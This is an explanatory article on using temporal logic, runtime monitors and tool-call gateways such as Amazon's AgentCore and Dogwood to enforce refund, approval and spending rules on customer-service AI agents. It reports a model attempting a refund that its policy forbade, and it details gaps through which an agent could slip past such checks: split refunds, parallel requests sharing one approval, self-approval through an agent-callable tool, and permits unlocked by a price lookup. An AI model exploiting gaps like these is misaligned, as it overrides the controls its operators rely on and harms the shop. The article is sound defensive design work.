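# Formal verification of policy compliance for AI agents that handle refunds, account changes and shipping

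## Tool calls, traces and temporal rules

Formal verification of policy compliance uses mathematical logic to check that an automated system follows a written set of rules. Here the system is a customer-service *agent*, a language model that calls software tools on behalf of a company's customers or staff. It can issue a refund, change the email address on an account or redirect a parcel. Companies had rules for such actions long before they had agents. For example, a large refund needs a supervisor's approval, a new payout account needs a second proof of identity, and the customer has to agree before anything changes. Most of these rules depend on what happened earlier and how long ago. *Temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for statements about sequences of events, can express many of them precisely enough for a program to decide whether a given action broke one.

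### How a customer-service agent works

A language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns that text into actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this system into a model, a tool runner and a runtime that passes text between the two. The runtime first gives the model a prompt, which in customer service contains the company's policy document, a description of the tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a message or a *tool call*, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, such as `issue_refund(charge, amount)`. If it returns a tool call, the tool runner executes it, which may change the company's database. The runtime then adds the call and its result to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call, and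 the customer receives that output.

Much of the research on rule-following agents uses one test bed, τ-bench, which simulates a retail shop and an airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it, and a peer-reviewed version, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, followed at the ICLR conference. The retail side has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, with fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. The airline side has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and thirteen tools, six of which make changes. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, a second language model plays the customer from a hidden script that fixes who the customer is and what they want. (A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can call tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.)

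The policy documents read like a staff handbook. The retail policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and postal code, before doing anything else. The agent may exchange an order only if its status is "delivered", and may cancel or modify a pending order only once. The airline policy prohibits modifying a basic economy ticket or cancelling it more than 24 hours after booking.

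In a sample conversation from Yao and colleagues, a customer asks to move a flight to a different city. The agent calls `get_reservation_details` and finds a basic economy ticket bought at 18:00 the day before. The policy doesn't allow the change, but the current time is 15:00, 21 hours after the booking, so the customer can still cancel. The agent offers to cancel and rebook, the customer says to just cancel, and the agent calls `cancel_reservation`. To get this right, the model had to combine the policy with the booking record and the current time.

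The tools in τ-bench enforce some rules. If the agent names a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and makes no change. Other rules appear only in the policy document. For example, the free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

The benchmark's scoring compares the final database with the correct one and checks the agent's messages for required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore receive full marks even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm. The final database is the same either way, so catching the skipped step requires looking at the sequence of events.

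### Why a policy in the prompt gives no guarantee

The simplest way to make an agent follow a policy is to put the policy in its prompt. This helps considerably by making compliant tool calls more likely, but it can't guarantee them because the model samples its output from a probability distribution. The basic agent loop doesn't check the resulting call against the policy. The customer's messages also enter the prompt and sometimes make compliant calls less likely.

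Kamath and colleagues give an example from τ-bench in which a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account, which the retail policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its system prompt but tried to make the PayPal refund anyway. Across their tests, Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.4% conformance to the tool-use rules without outside enforcement, and GPT-5 reached 83.7%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Completing the tasks was a separate difficulty that year. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of the airline tasks. A higher conformance rate would still not guarantee compliance. Even if a shop knows that its agent follows the refund rule 99% of the time, it doesn't know which refunds will break the rule, and a dishonest customer can keep trying until one does.

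The alternative is to put a check outside the model. A *gateway* is a point that the agent's tool calls pass through, where software can refuse them. A *monitor* is a program that reads the recorded events one by one and reports whether a rule holds. Both work regardless of how the model arrived at its call, but they require an unambiguous rule.

### A small policy and one run of an agent

The following policy is for an invented online shop, but each of its rules resembles ones that real companies have.

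- R1: verify the customer's identity for the same account within the 15 minutes before any account action.
- R2: a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval of that charge within the previous 30 minutes.
- R3: a refund above $5,000 needs two different supervisors.
- R4: changing the email address or payout account needs a second factor (such as a code sent to the customer's phone) within the previous 10 minutes.
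- R5: the customer must agree to the exact change before the agent makes it.
- R6: a delivery address may change only while the order is unshipped.

These rules need some interpretation. For R1, we assume that "account action" covers every refund and every change to the account or a delivery address.

The rules apply to a *trace*, the time-stamped sequence of events in one run of the agent. Papers differ on what counts as one event. Kamath and colleagues combine a call's tool name, arguments, result and the relevant database state just before the call into one event. For a gateway, it is more useful to split this into a *request event*, which records that the agent attempted a call, and a *response event*, which records that the call completed with some result. This prevents a rule from counting a request for approval as an approval, or a refund that the gateway refused as a completed refund.

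Here is a trace from the invented shop. It omits the chat messages and the requests that led to events 1, 2, 6 and 8.

| Event | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Response: identity check for account A17 succeeds |
| 2 | 10:02 | Response: supervisor Mara approves a refund of charge C88 |
| 3 | 10:05 | Request: refund $620 on charge C88, account A17 |
| 4 | 10:06 | Response: the refund on C88 completes |
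| 5 | 10:12 | Request: refund $540 on charge C91, account A17 |
| 6 | 10:14 | Response: Mara approves a refund of charge C91 |
| 7 | 10:18 | Request: refund $540 on charge C91, account A17 |
| 8 | 10:19 | Response: identity check for account A17 succeeds |
| 9 | 10:20 | Request: refund $540 on charge C91, account A17 |

The gateway refused the requests at events 5 and 7, so the trace has no responses to them. It stops at event 9, just before the gateway decides.

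A person reading the policy can see why it refused those two. At event 5, nobody had approved charge C91. By event 7, somebody had approved it, but the identity check was 18 minutes old. The task is to find a language for writing the policy so that a program can detect both problems.

### Building the logic

The simplest language states conditions on a single call, such as refusing any refund above some limit or to a blocked country. Many access-control systems work this way, including Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for Amazon's agent gateway, notes that standard Cedar policies evaluate only the current request. Such a rule can't distinguish event 3 from event 5, because both are requests to refund more than $500 on account A17, and the difference between them depends on event 2, which is not part of either request.

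*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, adds the rest of the sequence. It starts from plain statements that are true or false at each event, such as "a refund request occurs", joins them with the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and supplies operators that refer to other positions in the trace:

- X φ: φ holds at the next event.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at this event or at some later one.
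- G φ ("always"): φ holds at this event and at every later one.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at this event or at some later one, and φ holds at every event before that.

Logicians usually define these operators over infinite sequences. A customer-service chat ends, so the relevant version for agents is LTL over *finite* traces, in which F φ is true only if φ occurs by the last event. Researchers who study business processes also use finite traces, and *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, by Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues, calls finite-trace LTL a good basis for analysing and running flexible processes. A standard example, from *DECLARE* by Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, is a hotel's rule that every room service must eventually appear on a bill, written G (room_service → F bill).

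All of these operators look forward, and the shop's rules look back. It is possible to get around this. Leave out the 15 minutes, and R1 becomes "no account action until an identity check has succeeded, or no account action at all", which is

(¬action U verified) or G ¬action

Adding past operators to plain LTL does not increase the range of whole-trace properties it can express. But the equivalent formula without them describes the run from its first event onward, while a gateway checking a refund request needs a verdict on that request based only on past events. Forward-looking formulas also become clumsy when a permission can lapse and be restored.

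So the next step is to add *past-time operators*. Two are enough for the shop. Write σ, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at event i of the trace σ". Then "once", written O, and "since", written S, have these definitions:

σ, i ⊨ O φ if and only if there is some j ≤ i with σ, j ⊨ φ.

σ, i ⊨ φ S ψ if and only if there is some j ≤ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with j < k ≤ i.

O φ ("once") means that φ holds now or held at some earlier event. φ S ψ ("since") means that ψ held at some point and φ has held at every event after it, up to and including the present one. O ψ is the special case of φ S ψ in which φ is always true.

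R1 without its time limit can now be written as G (action → O verified), which can be checked at each action using only past events. R6 needs "since" because couriers sometimes bring parcels back. An order that has returned to the warehouse counts as unshipped, but ¬O shipped is false for it because it was shipped earlier. The formula ¬shipped S stocked, where "stocked" marks each arrival of the order on the warehouse shelf, means that nobody has shipped the order since it last arrived there. It therefore covers both returned orders and orders that have never left.

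On the trace, G (action → O verified) is true at every event, including event 7, where the check had expired. The plain order of events is too coarse, and R1 needs a *metric window*, a time bound on the operator. Let τᵢ be the time stamp of event i. Then

σ, i ⊨ O≤w φ if and only if there is some j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ w and σ, j ⊨ φ.

"Since" takes a window in the same way, which limits how long ago ψ can have held. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a slightly more general form that allows any interval as the window, so a rule can also require a minimum delay. With the window added, event 7 breaks R1 because 18 minutes is more than 15.

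Traces in research on agents often lack the times needed to check rules with time limits. Kamath and colleagues number the events in their traces but don't record when they happened. The same is true of *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a temporal-logic framework for scoring and blocking agents' tool calls. Numbered events are enough to check "before", but not "within the last 15 minutes", unless the events include a clock reading in their data.

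Event 5 is still a problem. A supervisor had approved a refund ten minutes earlier, so O≤30 approved is true at that point, and the formula has no way to say that the approval was for something else. *First-order temporal logic* removes the difficulty by adding variables for data. Instead of one statement "approved", there is a family of them, approved(c), one for each charge c, and the symbol ∀ ("for all") lets a rule range over every charge. The finished forms of R1 and R2 are

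R1: G ∀a (action(a) → O≤15 verified(a))

R2: G ∀c ∀m (refund(c, m) and m > 500 → O≤30 approved(c))

where a is an account, c a charge, m an amount in dollars, and the windows are in minutes. The same letter on both sides of the arrow does the work: the approval must concern the very charge that the refund concerns. R5, with its "exact change", depends on this even more heavily, and R3 needs two variables for supervisors along with the condition that they differ.

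Amazon's gateway has the same features under other names. The AWS documentation calls the windowed "once" `formerly within` and the windowed "since" `since within`. The sample policy there permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares returned a positive answer within the previous hour.

### R1 and R2 on the trace

Once the formulas are fixed, evaluating them is mechanical. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so every event that isn't a refund request automatically satisfies both rules.

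| Event | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: identity check, A17 | holds (no action) | holds (no refund request) |
| 2: approval, C88 | holds (no action) | holds (no refund request) |
| 3: request, C88, $620 | holds: check 5 minutes old | holds: approval of C88 3 minutes old |
| 4: refund completes | holds (no new request) | holds (no new request) |
| 5: request, C91, $540 | holds: check 12 minutes old | broken: no approval of C91 |
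| 6: approval, C91 | holds (no action) | holds (no refund request) |
| 7: request, C91, $540 | broken: check 18 minutes old | holds: approval of C91 4 minutes old |
| 8: identity check, A17 | holds (no action) | holds (no refund request) |
| 9: request, C91, $540 | holds: check 1 minute old | holds: approval of C91 6 minutes old |

So the gateway should let event 9 through, at least as far as R1 and R2 are concerned.

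Whether the trace as a whole complies with the policy depends on whether refund(c, m) stands for a request or a completed refund, which the English wording leaves open. The trace contains two violations if it stands for a request, but none if it stands for a completed refund, since the only refund completed was at event 4 and it complied. A gateway has to evaluate requests, because the money has gone by the time of the response. An auditor would more likely care about responses, though a long run of refused requests might be of interest for other reasons.

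The exercise also shows a gap in R2, which never says that an approval covers only one refund. If the agent now requested a second refund of $620 on C88, Mara's approval would be 18 minutes old and R2 would hold. The shop could fix this with "since" by requiring ¬refunded(c) S approved(c) at each large refund request on charge c, where refunded(c) stands for a completed refund. For C91 this formula is true at event 9, because no refund has completed since the approval at event 6. For C88 it is false from event 4 on, and a new approval of C88 would make it true again, as it should.

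### Counts and sums

R1 to R6 don't need arithmetic over the history, but many real policies do. For example, "No customer may receive more than $10,000 in 30 days" limits a total, and no fixed number of variables can capture a total over arbitrarily many payments.

Basin and colleagues explain MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time windows, using a rule that limits how much cash each user can withdraw in 30 days. At every event, the monitor adds up each user's withdrawals from the last 30 days. In their example log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30. Her total on day 30 is $12,000, which is over the limit, so MonPoly reports a violation with her name and the sum. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. Together these also exceed the limit, but they don't violate the rule because they are 40 days apart and never fall in the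 same window.

In such a rule, the logic treats the collected events as a set, which has no duplicates, so Alice's two identical $6,000 withdrawals would merge into one and she would wrongly pass. The formula therefore has to tag each withdrawal with its position in the trace. A refund cap for the shop would need the same tag, or two equal refunds to the same customer would count as one.

A counting rule also needs to specify whether the current event is included. The definition of "once" includes it, since j may equal i. Amazon's gateway does the same, and AWS warns that a rule counting refunds at the moment of a refund request counts that request too. A limit of three refunds per hour therefore requires the count, including the new request, to be at most 3.

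### Where the logic came from

These pieces come from program verification, business process management and database research. According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1990), Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer scientists in 1977. His paper, *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted a tense logic studied by the logicians Rescher and Urquhart to reason about programs such as operating systems, which are meant to run indefinitely. Thirty years later, DECLARE applied the logic to business processes. Pesic and colleagues objected that conventional workflow software makes the designer specify every permitted path, and proposed a list of constraints instead, with staff free to do anything the constraints do not forbid. Users choose constraints from graphical templates without seeing the underlying formulas. They can also mark a constraint as optional, in which case the software warns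 them before a violation but lets them proceed. MonPoly's algorithm, first published in 2008, extends a method Chomicki devised in the 1990s for checking rules about a database's history. Basin and colleagues call MonPoly's language metric first-order temporal logic. DECLARE's approach suits agents well because a shop can specify what must never happen in a conversation between a language model and a customer, even though nobody can map every path the conversation might take.

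### Safety rules and liveness rules

Pnueli divided most of the properties one wants from a program into two kinds. An invariance holds throughout every execution. An eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow, as when an operating system eventually grants every request. The later and broader terms are *safety* and *liveness*. What a gateway can do about a property depends on which kind it is.

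A rule is a safety rule if every violation of it becomes irreversible at some finite point in the trace. R1 to R6 are all safety rules. For example, once a refund on an unapproved charge has gone through, no later event, including a supervisor's approval, can make it comply with R2.

A liveness rule, such as "The shop answers every refund request", requires something to happen eventually. No finite part of a trace can show that the rule is broken, because the answer might still come later. If the trace is finite, the rule can be decided at its end, when no more events can follow. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave liveness rules out of the checks they make before each call and evaluate them when the agent has finished.

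A deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. "The shop answers every refund request within five days" is a safety rule because a violation is certain once five days have passed without an answer. MonPoly, the monitor by Basin and colleagues, accepts "eventually" only with an upper time limit, and it postpones its verdict until that time window has closed. One of their examples requires a manager to approve every published report within six days.

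But a gateway can't enforce even that rule, although it is a safety rule, because a gateway can only refuse calls and this rule is broken when no one makes the required call. The monitor can raise an alarm on the sixth day, but someone then has to act on it. The rules that a gateway can fully enforce are those that make an action depend on the past, and most rules about approvals, identity checks and consent are of this kind.

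### Three ways to check

People use the phrase "formal verification" for at least three different activities in this field, and the guarantees differ a great deal.

An auditor can check a finished trace against a formula, and anyone who applies the same formula to the same log gets the same verdict, which a language model judging a transcript does not guarantee. The method also scales to large logs. Basin and colleagues report that, in a study with Google, MonPoly processed logs of more than 26 billion events from a two-year period. A complete trace can also be graded. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a run by the share of the total weight that belongs to rules it did not violate. However, the result applies only to that run, and it comes too late to stop a wrongful refund.

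A monitor can also check compliance during the run, which is called *runtime verification*. It applies the same formula to the trace so far with the proposed call added at the end. With suitable bookkeeping, it can do this quickly, without rereading the whole history. If the monitor sits at a gateway, a call that would violate the rules is refused instead of being reported afterward. "Verified" then means that each call that went ahead satisfied the rules when it was checked. It doesn't cover future calls, which will face the same check.

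In its strict and older sense, verification means proving in advance that a property holds in every possible execution of a system. Pnueli describes a system by its states, its starting state and the permitted transitions between states. To prove that a property is invariant, one shows that it holds in the starting state and that every permitted transition preserves it, so by induction it always holds.

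One can prove in this way that an agent will never break R2, but only for the agent together with its gateway. A language model can in principle produce any tool call after any prompt, so the agent alone could issue a large refund without the required approval. Suppose the gateway executes a large refund only if the trace contains an approval of that charge from the last 30 minutes. The proof is by induction on the number of events. Before the first event the agent has made no refunds, so nothing has broken R2. If nothing has broken R2 after n events, then event n + 1 either is not a large refund, and so can't break R2, or is a large refund that passed the gateway's check, and so satisfies R2. Later events can't change whether an earlier refund complied, because R2 looks only backward. So no execution contains a large refund that breaks R2, whatever the model does and whatever the customer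 types.

The proof's strength is that it makes no assumptions about the model, but it relies on several about the rest of the shop. It assumes that no refund can bypass the gateway, that the gateway's program correctly computes the formula, that the clock is right, and that negligible time passes between the check and the refund. It also assumes that approvals in the trace are genuine. If a thief has Mara's password, approved(C91) enters the log just as it would if Mara had typed it, and R2 still holds.

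## Refund approvals, spending limits and dual approval

As a formula, R2 requires O≤30 approved(c) at every request to refund more than $500 on a charge c. A shop can also write the rule in Dogwood, a policy language that Amazon released in 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past calls, and Amazon's agent gateway, AgentCore, evaluates it. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* contains almost the same rule for an imaginary bank. With the shop's field names, the first part of it refuses every refund above $500:

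```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
```

The second part lifts the refusal if the history contains a suitable approval:

```
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.approved: true,
    input.charge: context.input.charge
  }
};
```

`context.input.charge` is the charge in the refund request, and `input.charge` is the charge in the earlier approval. Setting them equal has the same effect as repeating c in the formula. The rule matches only a response event with `approved: true`, so a request for approval alone doesn't count. The `eventResource` line restricts matches to events at the same gateway. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* requires that line in every temporal condition, although the bank example leaves it out.

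Because this rule is a `forbid`, a permit added later can't bypass it. Dogwood refuses a call unless some `permit` applies to it, and a `forbid` overrides any permit. Suppose the shop had instead written R2 as a permit with an approval condition, and somebody later added a second permit for refunds during business hours. A $620 refund at noon would then need no approval, because the second permit would be enough to allow it.

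### What the approval has to cover

The rule ties the approval to a charge and a time window. The link to a charge stopped the refund at event 5 of the earlier trace. Without the window, an approval from Monday would still allow a refund on Friday, even though a colleague may have settled the complaint another way by then. AgentCore prevents this because AWS requires every temporal condition to have a window of at most 24 hours.

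Neither version ties the approval to an amount. If Mara agrees to refund $620 on C88 and the agent then requests $4,900 on the same charge, R2 holds. In the bank example the trouble begins with the tool: `request_approval` takes only a charge, so the log never contains the amount that the supervisor agreed to. The shop has to add an amount to the tool before any rule can use it. The condition on a refund then becomes

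refund(c, m) and m > 500 → ∃n (m ≤ n and O≤30 approved(c, n))

where ∃ means "there is" and n is the approved amount. Requiring m = n would be stricter and easier to write in Dogwood. Amazon's share-sale policy does this by matching the number of shares exactly. But if the agent then discovers a $5 restocking fee, it has to go back to Mara for permission to refund less.

Later events also have no effect on "once". If Mara approves at 10:00 and changes her mind at 10:10, O≤30 approved(c, n) stays true until 10:30. To let her withdraw an approval, the shop needs "since", as in ¬withdrawn(c) S≤30 approved(c, n), and a tool that records the withdrawal. AWS documents the same pattern, in which a later event cancels a confirmation.

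### One approval, one refund

The earlier repair of R2 also used "since", to make an approval good for a single refund. Combined with the amount and the window, the condition is

refund(c, m) and m > 500 → ∃n (m ≤ n and (¬refunded(c) S≤30 approved(c, n)))

Here refund(c, m) stands for a request. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a rule of this kind for an imaginary private bank. Each trade over $25,000 needs its own approval from the advisor. The policy permits a trade if it costs less than $25,000, or if the advisor has given an approval in the last 24 hours and no trade has completed since. The policy correctly refuses a second large trade after the first has completed, which is the case the post tests, but it does worse on other sequences.

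| What happens after one approval | Verdict on the last request |
|---|---|
| A $15,000 trade completes, then the agent requests a $30,000 trade | Refused |
| The agent requests a $30,000 trade, then another before the first completes | Allowed, as was the first |
| The agent requests a $900,000 trade in a security the advisor never discussed | Allowed |

In the first sequence, the small trade didn't need the approval but used it up anyway, because the left side of the "since" covers every completed trade. This is a fairly harmless nuisance, because the advisor only has to approve again. The shop's formula has a milder form of the same defect. A $20 postage refund on C88 would use up Mara's $620 approval on C88, unless refunded(c) stands only for completed refunds above $500.

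The third sequence passes because the policy accepts any approval at this gateway with the status "approved", without comparing the security or the cost.

The second sequence is the serious problem. When the agent makes its second request, the first trade is still pending, so no trade has completed since the approval and both trades pass. AgentCore handles authorization requests within a session one at a time, but the second decision can still come before the first trade completes and its response event exists. AWS tells developers to wait for one call's response before sending a call that depends on it, but an agent that sends calls in parallel doesn't wait, and a rule meant to restrain the agent shouldn't rely on the agent to do so.

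Trying to fix this by letting a *request* use up the approval, with "no trade request has occurred since" in place of "no trade has completed since", makes the policy refuse every large trade. By definition, the left side of S must hold at every event after the approval, including the present one, which is itself a trade request. AWS warns of the same problem in a rule that imposes a waiting period between transfers.

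One way out is an operator for the event just before the present one. Write Y φ ("previously") for "there is an event before this one, and φ holds there". The shop can then require

O≤30 approved(c) and Y (¬requested(c) S approved(c))

where requested(c) stands for a refund request above $500 on charge c that the gateway let through, apart from the one now awaiting a decision. The first part says that the approval is recent enough. The second says that, up to the previous event, no such request had followed the latest approval. A first refund passes, and a second one fails even if the first is still pending.

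AWS doesn't list such an operator among those for its gateway, but counting can do nearly the same job. The rule would allow a large refund only if the number of large refund requests on the charge in the last 30 minutes, including the present one, is no greater than the number of approvals of the charge in that time. After one approval, the first request passes and the second fails. If Mara approves the same charge twice in a row, counting allows two refunds, while the "previously" version allows one. With either repair, a refund that fails at the card company still uses up the approval, so Mara has to approve it again.

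Amazon's trade policy also has a problem because the post writes several limits on trades as separate permits, including one that applies whenever the agent has looked up a market price in the last 30 seconds. According to the post, a request goes ahead if all policies permit it, but the language's documented rule requires only one applicable permit. If the gateway follows the documented rule, an agent can make a $30,000 trade without approval by checking a price first. The `forbid … unless` form that Amazon uses for refunds avoids this.

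### Two supervisors

R3 requires two different supervisors for a refund above $5,000. It doesn't give a time limit, so assume the same 30 minutes as R2. It also doesn't say whether a supervisor can approve her own request. If Mara asks the agent to refund $6,000, approves it, and gets a colleague to approve it too, then two different supervisors have approved but only one of them was checking somebody else's work. A stricter version excludes the requester:

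R3: G ∀c ∀m ∀r (refund(c, m, r) and m > 5,000 → ∃s ∃t (s ≠ t and s ≠ r and t ≠ r and O≤30 approved(c, s) and O≤30 approved(c, t)))

Here r is the person the agent is acting for, and s and t are supervisors. The amount and single-use conditions from R2 also apply to each approval, but the formula omits them for readability.

R3 needs variables because of the condition s ≠ t. In plain temporal logic, "once approved and once approved" means the same as "once approved", since a single event satisfies both halves. A rule could require two separate approval events, but Mara could satisfy it alone by clicking twice. A shop with a fixed staff could avoid variables by listing every acceptable pair, such as Mara and Tomas or Mara and Priya. With 20 supervisors, that makes 190 pairs for each charge, and the shop would have to rewrite the rule after every hire.

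One sample policy in Amazon's documentation comes close to requiring dual approval. It allows an action only after at least two qualifying events, but AWS notes that `count` cannot require them to come from different callers. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists another operator in the language, `count_distinct_within`, which counts distinct values. With it, R3 could require at least two different approvers other than the requester. The gateway's documentation lists only `count` and `sum`, so a shop would need to check whether AgentCore accepts `count_distinct_within` before relying on it.

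The idea behind R3 is *separation of duty*, which is much older than AI agents. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, and that separation of duty is one of their main defences. A company divides a transaction into parts and has different people carry them out. In purchasing, for example, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorizes the payment, so an employee would need an accomplice to make the company pay for goods that never arrived.

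R3 is a special case in which two people do the same thing. The more general form, for a shop that wants the warehouse to confirm a return before a supervisor approves the refund, would be

refund(c, m, r) → ∃p ∃s (p ≠ s and p ≠ r and s ≠ r and O returned(c, p) and O≤30 approved(c, s))

where p is the warehouse worker who recorded the return. The logic is no harder, because it again compares names across past events. What it compares are identifiers, however. One person with two staff accounts satisfies s ≠ t, and so do two supervisors who approve whatever the other one sends them. Whether enough eligible supervisors are on shift is a separate question about the rule set.

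### Where the approver's name comes from

A formula can only compare names that the log contains. Every event in AgentCore has a field called `eventPrincipal` for the identity that made the call, but comparing this field across two approvals does not work.

According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the gateway groups events into histories by session ID and the caller's authenticated identity, so two people who use the same session ID still get separate histories. Suppose a customer is chatting with the agent, and Mara logs in under her own name and calls an approval tool. Her approval goes into her history. The agent's refund request belongs to the customer's history, which contains no approval, so R2 blocks the refund.

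Alternatively, the agent can call `request_approval`, which contacts a supervisor and returns the answer. This records the approval in the right history, but under the customer's identity, because AgentCore passes the original caller's identity along with the agent's tool calls. `eventPrincipal` is therefore the customer for both approvals that R3 needs. Turning authentication off would merge the histories of everyone who uses the same session ID, but the gateway would then have no caller identities to compare. AWS calls temporal policies on a gateway without authentication "advisory only".

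Checking R3 requires the approval tool to return the supervisor's name, in a field such as `output.approver`. Amazon's example tool returns only true or false, so no language, however expressive, could check R3 against that log.

The name must also be in the result, not the arguments, because the agent writes the arguments. Amazon's refund and share-sale policies correctly check the approval itself in the result, using `output.approved`. The private-bank policy instead checks `input.status: "approved"`, which is an argument of a tool called `approve_trade`. The post doesn't describe that tool, but if the agent can call it and it completes without asking a human, the agent can approve its own trades. A rule about who may call `approve_trade` wouldn't obviously help, since the agent acts under the advisor's identity.

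### Split refunds and running totals

R2 and R3 each apply to a single refund, so an agent can avoid them by splitting a refund into smaller ones. Three refunds of $480 on three charges total $1,440, and none of them needs approval. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the same problem as a reason for temporal policies, using the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a customer with three faulty items asks for three refunds.

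The remedy is to apply the threshold to a running total. Let T(a) be the sum of all refund requests on account a in the last 24 hours, including the present one. Then the rule is

G ∀a ∀c ∀m (refund(a, c, m) and T(a) > 500 → O≤30 approved(c))

Of the three $480 refunds, the first passes with a total of $480, and the second needs approval because it brings the total to $960. In Dogwood, `sum` computes T(a), again with each event tagged by its position.

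This version is too strict in one respect. Once Mara has approved a $620 refund, the total stays above $500 for a day, and even a $10 refund needs her approval. A better total leaves out refunds that a supervisor has already approved, by summing only the past events at which

refund(a, c, m) and ¬O≤30 approved(c)

was true. The inner "once" looks back from the time of that earlier refund, not from the present. The $620 no longer counts, the $10 refund passes, and the unapproved refunds on one account still can't exceed $500 in any 24 hours.

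What a total covers also determines which split refunds it catches. A total per charge misses the three $480 refunds, while a total per account misses refunds split across one customer's several accounts. A total over everything the agent does would catch both, but then one busy morning could block refunds for unrelated customers. In AgentCore, every total also restarts from zero with each new session ID.

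The sum must also cover every route money can leave by. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an Amazon sandbox that records shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic in one event history. One suggested use is to cap a payments service at $100 a day. With separate histories, an agent could reach its limit through the refund tool and then send more money with a script.

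It is easy to write a spending limit that adds up the wrong events. Amazon's private-bank post limits trades to $60,000 per session, but the published policy sums the `cost` field of requests to `get_market_price`, a tool that looks up prices, so as written it would not count trades at all. It also matters whether a total equal to the limit is allowed. One AWS example refuses a transfer when the total reaches 3,000, so two transfers of 1,000 pass and the third fails. Another refuses only when the total exceeds $50,000, so a total of exactly $50,000 is allowed.

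Even with a correct window, someone who gets $490 a day never exceeds a limit of $500 in 24 hours. Catching this requires a longer window than AgentCore allows. "Per day" can also mean either any 24-hour period or a calendar day. Dogwood uses sliding windows, and AWS says that a limit that resets at midnight needs a different control.

Marc Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, suggests allowing only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. This bound needs no window, and it keeps total refunds from exceeding total sales, whatever anyone types into the chat. It is very loose, and it rules out two partial refunds on one order. But splitting a refund into smaller ones can't get around it, because each order can be refunded only once.

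### Requests, responses and refused attempts

Every running total must count either requests or completed calls. InfoQ reports an example from Amazon in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and sends three $2,000 transfers at once, before any of them has completed. The cap works here only if the total counts requests, since none of the transfers would yet appear in a total of completed calls.

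| Transfer | Sum of completed transfers | Sum of requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0: allowed | $2,000: allowed |
| Second $2,000 | $0: allowed | $4,000: allowed |
| Third $2,000 | $0: allowed | $6,000: refused |

A rule that sums completed transfers allows all three, and $6,000 leaves the account. Adding the current amount to that sum doesn't help, because none of the transfers has completed when the others are checked, so each check totals only $2,000. The rule that let two trades share one approval failed for the same reason, since it also depended on a completion that came too late. Summing requests works if the gateway decides one request at a time, because a request event exists as soon as the gateway has made its decision, and the next decision includes it.

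Summing requests can also overstate the total refunded if refused requests are included. For example, if refunds are capped at $5,000 per account per 24 hours and the log records every attempt as a request event, as the shop's trace does, refused requests would count toward the cap.

| Time | Request | Sum of attempts | Verdict | Actually paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Allowed | $3,000 |
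| 09:10 | $2,500 | $5,500 | Refused | $3,000 |
| 09:20 | $400 | $5,900 | Refused | $3,000 |
| 09:30 | $400 | $6,300 | Refused | $3,000 |

The gateway is right to refuse the $2,500, which would have brought the payments to $5,500. But the $400 refund would have brought them to only $3,400, and the rule refuses it because it also counts the refused $2,500. If the agent stops trying at 09:30, the $3,000 drops out of the window the next morning and the refund can go through. If it retries every ten minutes, the refused attempts add $57,600 a day to the total and the account stays blocked indefinitely. A customer, or someone posing as one, could block every refund on an account for a day with one message requesting $6,000, because the refused request would count toward the limit.

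Amazon's pages are inconsistent about whether AgentCore works this way. According to AWS, the gateway records a request event for each authorized request and an error event for each denied one, so denied attempts would not be included in the sum. But the post on writing policies from natural language says summing request events includes every transfer the agent attempted, and that a denied refund still counts towards a limit on attempts. A shop can check by requesting a $6,000 refund and then a $100 one in a test session with a $5,000 cap. If the gateway allows the second refund, denied attempts don't count.

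Sometimes they should. AWS recommends counting attempts for both rate limits and spending caps. For a rate limit this makes sense, since "no more than three refund attempts an hour" is partly meant to stop someone from probing the rules, and a refused probe is still a probe. A spending cap is about money, and what it should count is money that has gone or may still go. That means every request the gateway allowed, minus those that later failed:

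Spent(a) = the sum of m over all calls k with O≤24h allowed(k, a, m) and ¬O failed(k)

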